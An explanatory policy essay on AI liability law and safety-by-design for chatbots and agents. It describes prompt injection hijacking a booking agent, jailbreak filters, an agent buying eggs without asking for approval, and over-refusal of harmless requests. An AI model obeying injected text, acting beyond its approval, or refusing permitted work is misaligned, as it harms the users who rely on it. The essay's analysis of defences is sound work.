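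A federal law that displaced state law could leave injured people with nobody to sue unless it gave them a federal claim. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the broadest such proposal, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, from a budget bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year freeze in a draft bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also included transparency rules and outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

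Senate negotiators were working in September on another plan that would override state AI laws and require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That duty could help prevent a biological attack, but it would do little for a patient who received bad medical advice. The plan's effect on that patient would depend mainly on whether the "state AI laws" it overrides include ordinary state law on negligence and defective products. The AI LEAD Act is safer because it overrides state law only where the two conflict and lets states provide stronger protections.

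The White House has sent mixed signals about AI liability. According to The Fulcrum, its March framework asked Congress to limit developers' liability but let states enforce their own laws protecting children and consumers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules. If lawsuits replace rules, limiting who can be sued weakens the main remaining safeguard.

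Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on AI testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They take control in January, but President Trump could veto anything they pass.

### Shielding developers when professionals use AI

The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by the Republican Cynthia Lummis, is the most carefully argued proposal for a shield from liability. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical details, including the product's hidden instructions, and clearly describe its known limitations and the ways it fails to professionals. The developer would have 30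 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new kind of failure, and could lose protection for harm caused by a late update. The bill would not protect recklessness or deliberate misconduct. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*.

Supporters of the shield can argue that a doctor knows the patient, has training and insurance, and decides whether to follow the software. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Lummis's office, stresses that professionals would still have to verify outputs and stand behind their advice. The shield would also give developers a strong reason to disclose faults they might otherwise keep quiet about for fear of lawsuits. Disclosure is valuable because people catch more of an AI system's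 errors when they know where it tends to fail.

American drug law offers a partial precedent. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, a drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by properly warning their doctors. But the rule mainly concerns warnings, so it generally does not excuse a company for making pills at ten times the intended strength. By contrast, the RISE Act would also protect a developer from negligence and product defect claims.

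The bill defines an error to include false or incomplete output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". A developer could therefore publish an honest description of a poor product, carelessly leave a foreseeable fault in it, and still be immune as long as it was not reckless. The bill sets no minimum standard of accuracy. It also relies on professionals to catch the software's errors, which even very experienced radiologists often failed to do.

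If a jury thought the developer half to blame for a $500,000 injury, the patient, who never chose the software, might have to recover that half from the doctor and hospital or go without it, depending on the state's rules for dividing fault. A better law would keep the disclosure requirements and let developers use good disclosure as evidence of reasonable care, without giving them immunity.

The shield would not apply when someone consults a chatbot directly, because no professional is involved. Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* argues that a company whose chatbot gives medical or legal advice should be liable for it as a doctor or lawyer would be. That would protect users much better than a notice, but some companies might respond by refusing medical questions altogether, which would most hurt people who cannot afford a doctor.

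### Shielding developers from users' crimes

The best argument for the White House's proposed shield against lawsuits over users' crimes is that being sued is costly even for a developer that would eventually win. Whether a crime was foreseeable is often a question for a jury, so a case can involve years of evidence-gathering. After a shooting, a jury may also see warning signs in questions that looked ordinary when the gunman asked them. Small developers might settle weak claims, and large ones might make their products more restrictive.

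A 2005 US federal law already gives gun makers this kind of protection, barring most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously relied on it to block Mexico's lawsuit against Smith & Wesson. But even this law has exceptions, including for a seller who supplies a gun to someone likely to misuse it and for a company that knowingly breaks a gun sales law when the violation causes the harm.

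The main argument against a liability shield for AI developers is that ordinary law already protects those who could not have foreseen the crime. A shield would therefore change the outcome mainly for developers who could have foreseen it and failed to take a reasonable precaution, including any that flagged an account for planning violence and then did nothing. The victim could still sue the criminal, but most criminals cannot pay for a lifetime of medical care.

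Congress could reduce the cost of weak lawsuits without protecting careless developers. It could let judges order a developer to hand over the user's conversations and any safety flags on the account, then dismiss the case early if the developer had no specific sign of danger and the request looked ordinary. This would spare most developers a long trial and still let victims find out what the developer knew.

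## What design can take over from users, and what it costs them

When a court makes a careless developer pay, the victim has already been hurt. To prevent injuries, safety engineers follow the hierarchy of controls, which puts design before warnings and training. The US health agency CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* lists five levels for workplaces. An employer should first try to eliminate the hazard, then substitute something safer, then add engineering controls such as barriers or ventilation. Training and other changes to working practices come fourth, and protective equipment such as gloves comes last.

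The top three levels rank above the rest because they work "without significant human interaction". A factory that stops using a toxic solvent protects even tired workers, while gloves protect only those who wear them. But a substitute can bring new risks. Removing a hazard from an existing process can be difficult, though at the design stage it may be the simplest and cheapest option. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that AI research neglects this kind of design in favour of filters, monitoring and better-behaved models.

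### From factory rule to law

The EU's AI Act applies a similar order to developers of high-risk systems. Under Article 9(5), they must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". For risks they cannot eliminate, they must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. Finally, they must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. They must also consider how much knowledge they can expect a deployer to have.

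Paragraph 5 allows some remaining risk if it is "judged to be acceptable", and the developer will usually make that judgment. The duties also begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Most shopping agents and general-purpose chatbots are not high-risk systems, so following the order is good practice for them but not a legal requirement.

American security policy moved in the same direction in 2023, when the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* declared that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks" and that one errant click should not endanger national security. The Biden administration wanted Congress to make software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, and to stop those with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. The proposed law, which Congress did not pass, would also have given companies that followed good practice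 a safe harbour from lawsuits.

The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, tried persuasion instead. According to Cybersecurity Dive, its Secure by Design programme was voluntary. The programme's main achievement was a pledge by software makers to make progress on seven goals, including stronger logins and fewer default passwords. CISA compared the effort to Nader's campaign against carmakers who had blamed crashes on "user errors". The programme's two leaders resigned in April 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). The agency's acting director told CyberScoop that it would keep urging companies to design secure products "instead of passing the cost of poorly designed products on to consumers".

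The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy does not mention new regulation or liability for American companies, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) notes. It warns against reducing cyber defence to a "costly checklist", The Record reported. The CISA pledge is still in place and had 367 signatories by mid-2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*.

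Signatures are only promises, however, and the flaws have been slow to disappear. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that 41.5 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have ranked among the most common nearly every year since 2019. CISA found that most break-ins in 2024 and 2025 came from criminals scanning the internet for known flaws in badly written software, which requires no careless click from anyone. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that the former leaders of CISA's Secure by Design programme started their own software safety organisation in November.

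The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes secure design compulsory for most software and devices that connect to a network. Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) lists the main rules, which include selling products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and actively exploited flaws within 24 hours, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The design rules start in December 2027 and exempt products already on the market. They are also meant to protect against attackers, so a chatbot that gives the wrong dose for a child would not break them.

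### An agent with an inbox and a card

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book a hotel for a cousin's wedding and email the details to her brother. The agent can read her email and pay for things. It might book the wrong dates, or a prompt injection on a hotel's website might make it forward her messages to a criminal.

The developer should start by removing access that the task does not require. The agent needs only the wedding invitation, but access to the whole inbox exposes twenty years of messages. An inbox also receives password-reset links, so whoever controls it can take over her other accounts. For payment, the agent could use a single-use card number instead of her banking login. OpenAI trained the 2025 version of ChatGPT's agent to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking, a spokesperson told Sherwood News. When a site requires a login, the agent hands control of the browser to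 the user.

OpenAI tells users to enable only the apps they need for each task, which leaves the strongest control to people who may forget to use it. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asks what permissions an agent needs when it reads someone's calendar and email. A developer could settle that question for every user by having the agent request access one task at a time.

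Meta proposed in 2025 that an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and acting on the outside world. The wedding task involves all three. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, describes a safer way to combine them. One model plans the steps using only the user's request, so the hotel's website cannot change the plan. Another model reads the website but cannot act. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and can refuse to send a private message to an address found on a web page.

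The protected agent was somewhat less useful, completing 77 per cent of a standard set of tasks compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected one. Hostile text could still steer the protected agent towards a bad hotel. The developer should bear that risk, because the user never sees the text.

The agent's actions should also be easy to undo. It can hold the email to her brother for ten minutes before sending it, and archive messages instead of deleting them. Bookings that can be cancelled may cost extra. If a refundable room costs $220 and a non-refundable one $200, the refundable room is cheaper on average only if the chance of cancelling is above about one in eleven. A good agent makes mistakes less often than that, so it should choose free cancellation when a hotel offers it, but not always pay extra for a refundable room. The woman bears the risk of noticing a wrong date too late. Nobody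 can undo the leak of a private message, so removing access matters even more for email than for payments.

A spending cap limits losses even if nobody notices a mistake. Beeble, a company blog, describes agent payments through Visa in which users set limits, such as $200 per purchase. If a user also capped spending at $500 a month, a hijacked agent could spend no more than that each month, as long as the card company enforces the caps and the agent cannot change them.

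Small mistakes would still get through. AARP recounts that in February 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, only to find cheap eggs, but it bought a dozen for $31. Beeble reports that Visa's usual dispute rules cover purchases that a customer did not intend to authorise. If that is right, the bank or the shop may bear such losses. If not, the user bears them, unless she can recover the money from the developer.

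According to Futurism, OpenAI had said Operator should ask for approval before placing an order. The egg purchase shows the weakness of relying on a model's training to make it ask. If the payment system had rejected every charge Fowler had not confirmed, the purchase would have failed whatever the model did.

Approval prompts rank below caps because they depend on the user's attention, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. An agent can keep prompts rare by asking only when a mistake would cost more than a set amount. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 is wrong, a user who sees few prompts catches half of the mistakes, and reading a prompt takes 12 cents' worth of her time. Asking is then worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $240. Wrongly buying a box of eggs would cost far less than that, but wrongly booking a weekend in a hotel may cost more. The agent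 should always ask before sending money to a stranger or emailing a copy of a passport, because both are hard or impossible to reverse.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a broader rule for agents in businesses. By default, a person must approve any action that changes data, but whoever builds the agent can change this. Keeping prompts for harmless actions risks approval fatigue, while removing all prompts exposes colleagues to a risk they had no say in. It is fair to hold a user responsible for approving a booking with the wrong date if the prompt clearly displayed the date. But if the prompt didn't mention that the room was non-refundable, the company that designed the prompt should bear the loss.

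Instructions to users can therefore add little. OpenAI's advice to make narrow requests is useful, and users still bear the risk of a careless request. Its advice to stop a task if something looks suspicious helps less, because few users will be watching.

### A chatbot and a dose of medicine

The same order applies to the pharmacy's chat assistant.

| Control | What the assistant does | Risk that remains | Who bears it |
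|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Takes doses from a table that pharmacists have checked | The table contains a mistake | Pharmacy chain |
| Guard against it | Asks for the child's weight and the syrup's strength, and blocks any dose above the safe maximum | The parent enters the wrong strength | Parent, if the question was clear |
| Ask for one check | Shows the strength it assumed and asks the parent to compare it with the bottle | The parent skips the check | Parent, but the child can still claim from a careless chain |
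| Inform | Lists questions it cannot handle, such as those about combining medicines | The parent has to find help elsewhere | Parent |

A general-purpose chatbot cannot rely on a fixed table for every medical question, so its developer has to improve the model. OpenAI did this for conversations about mental health in October 2025, with help from more than 170 clinicians. In tests OpenAI designed on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as intended 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the version released that August. Users had to do nothing to get this improvement, but 9 per cent of the answers still fell short.

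### When protection gets in the way

The most obvious drawback of protective design is that it can refuse harmless requests. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard safety instructions, refused 38 per cent of them outright.

Better design can protect against misuse with fewer unnecessary refusals. In early 2025 Anthropic reported on filters intended to stop people from tricking its model into helping with chemical weapons. In its tests, the filters cut the share of successful attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. If the rise was real, it would mean 3.8 million extra refusals for every billion requests. The filters also raised the cost of running the model by about 24 per cent. OpenAI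 has trained newer models to give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing the whole request.

A chatbot can take choices away from adults without refusing their requests. In September 2025 ChatGPT began sending some sensitive or emotional messages to a different model than the user had selected. Paying customers complained that they had not agreed to this. The next month Altman admitted that OpenAI's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems".

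### Proving your age

OpenAI introduced parental controls the same September. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set quiet hours and turn off features such as voice and image generation. They cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI alerts them if its reviewers see signs that the child may self-harm. Fowler tested the controls for the *Washington Post* and bypassed them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. An alert took about a day to arrive. The alerts also depend on the parent being a safe person to tell, which is not true in every family.

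In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age-estimation software, which can protect teenagers whose parents haven't set up any controls. Adults misclassified as children can prove their age to an outside company with a selfie or an identity document. Suppose 90 million adults and 10 million children use a chatbot, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each group. It would treat 4.5 million adults as children and 500,000 children as adults. A more cautious setting would protect more children, but more adults would have to prove their age or accept a restricted product.

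Those proofs of age create a hazard of their own. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users through a contractor that handled appeals over age checks. That November, Character.AI took a more drastic step and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This removes the risk of those conversations for the teenagers it correctly identifies, but it also ends them for the many who were using the chatbots harmlessly.

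### Reading conversations and calling the police

Companies cannot spot a dangerous user without examining conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its reviewers might refer threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it told the Canadian government that it would have reported the shooter's first account under its revised rules. That change could prevent an attack but also lead to more false alarms.

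In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before an appointment. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, which held years of emails and photographs, as the *New York Times* reported in 2022. Software that finds real abuse is valuable enough to justify some false alarms, but a company that acts on what the software flags should have a person who can correct the mistakes.

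People who know they may be watched may also stop asking questions. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell by about a fifth after news of mass surveillance by the US government. A private company's safety checks may worry people less, but asking a chatbot about suicide or illness is often more personal than reading an encyclopedia article.

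### Who sets the limits

The CDC recommends engineering controls that users cannot modify or interfere with. This makes sense for the guard on a factory press, because an employer in a hurry might pressure workers to remove it. On someone's own computer, the same principle gives the manufacturer more control over the owner.

Readers of Schneier's essay on security design raised this objection in 2016. One wrote that talk of making things safe is code for losing freedom, and another that people who switch off automatic updates want control over their own machines. A third replied that safety measures always prevent something, as the ban on drunk driving does. That is true, but voters can change a driving law, whereas users have no vote on a company's settings and may not know what they are.

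A company can also use safety as an excuse to keep out a rival. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its browser agent from shopping on Amazon for customers, citing security among other concerns. Perplexity called this bullying. Amazon has a legitimate reason to know when software is using a customer's account, but it also sells its own shopping assistant and earns money from ads that an agent might ignore. A court or regulator should be able to examine such a restriction, because the company that benefits from it is a poor judge of whether it is necessary.

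### Safe settings that adults can change

Many of these drawbacks are smaller if the safe setting is a default that users can change. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to turn on automatic security updates by default, where suitable, and to provide a clear, easy way to opt out. This protects owners who ignore the settings and leaves control with those who want it.

Microsoft's experience suggests that a default can do a lot to protect users even when they can change it. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros (small programs inside documents) in Office files from the internet. Users could still unblock files they trusted. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macros fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, as Microsoft announced and started the change. Many attackers switched to other kinds of file, so attacks overall fell by less.

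A default can also be so irritating that nearly everyone abandons it. Most users of Claude Code had at some point turned off or relaxed its approval prompts, so the company learned little from those changes about how much risk each user wanted to take. If nearly everyone changes a setting, the developer should redesign it before treating the change as each user's informed choice.

Adults should have the most freedom over settings that mainly affect themselves, such as how frankly a chatbot discusses illness or how much an agent may spend. They have a much weaker claim to switch off a block on sexualised pictures of other people. Children, and adults in a crisis, may need limits that they cannot remove with one click.

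The woman booking a hotel might reasonably raise her agent's monthly cap from $500 to $3,000 to pay for a family holiday. The payment company should tell her that she could now lose up to $3,000. The cap should return to $500 after the holiday, since she will probably forget to lower it.
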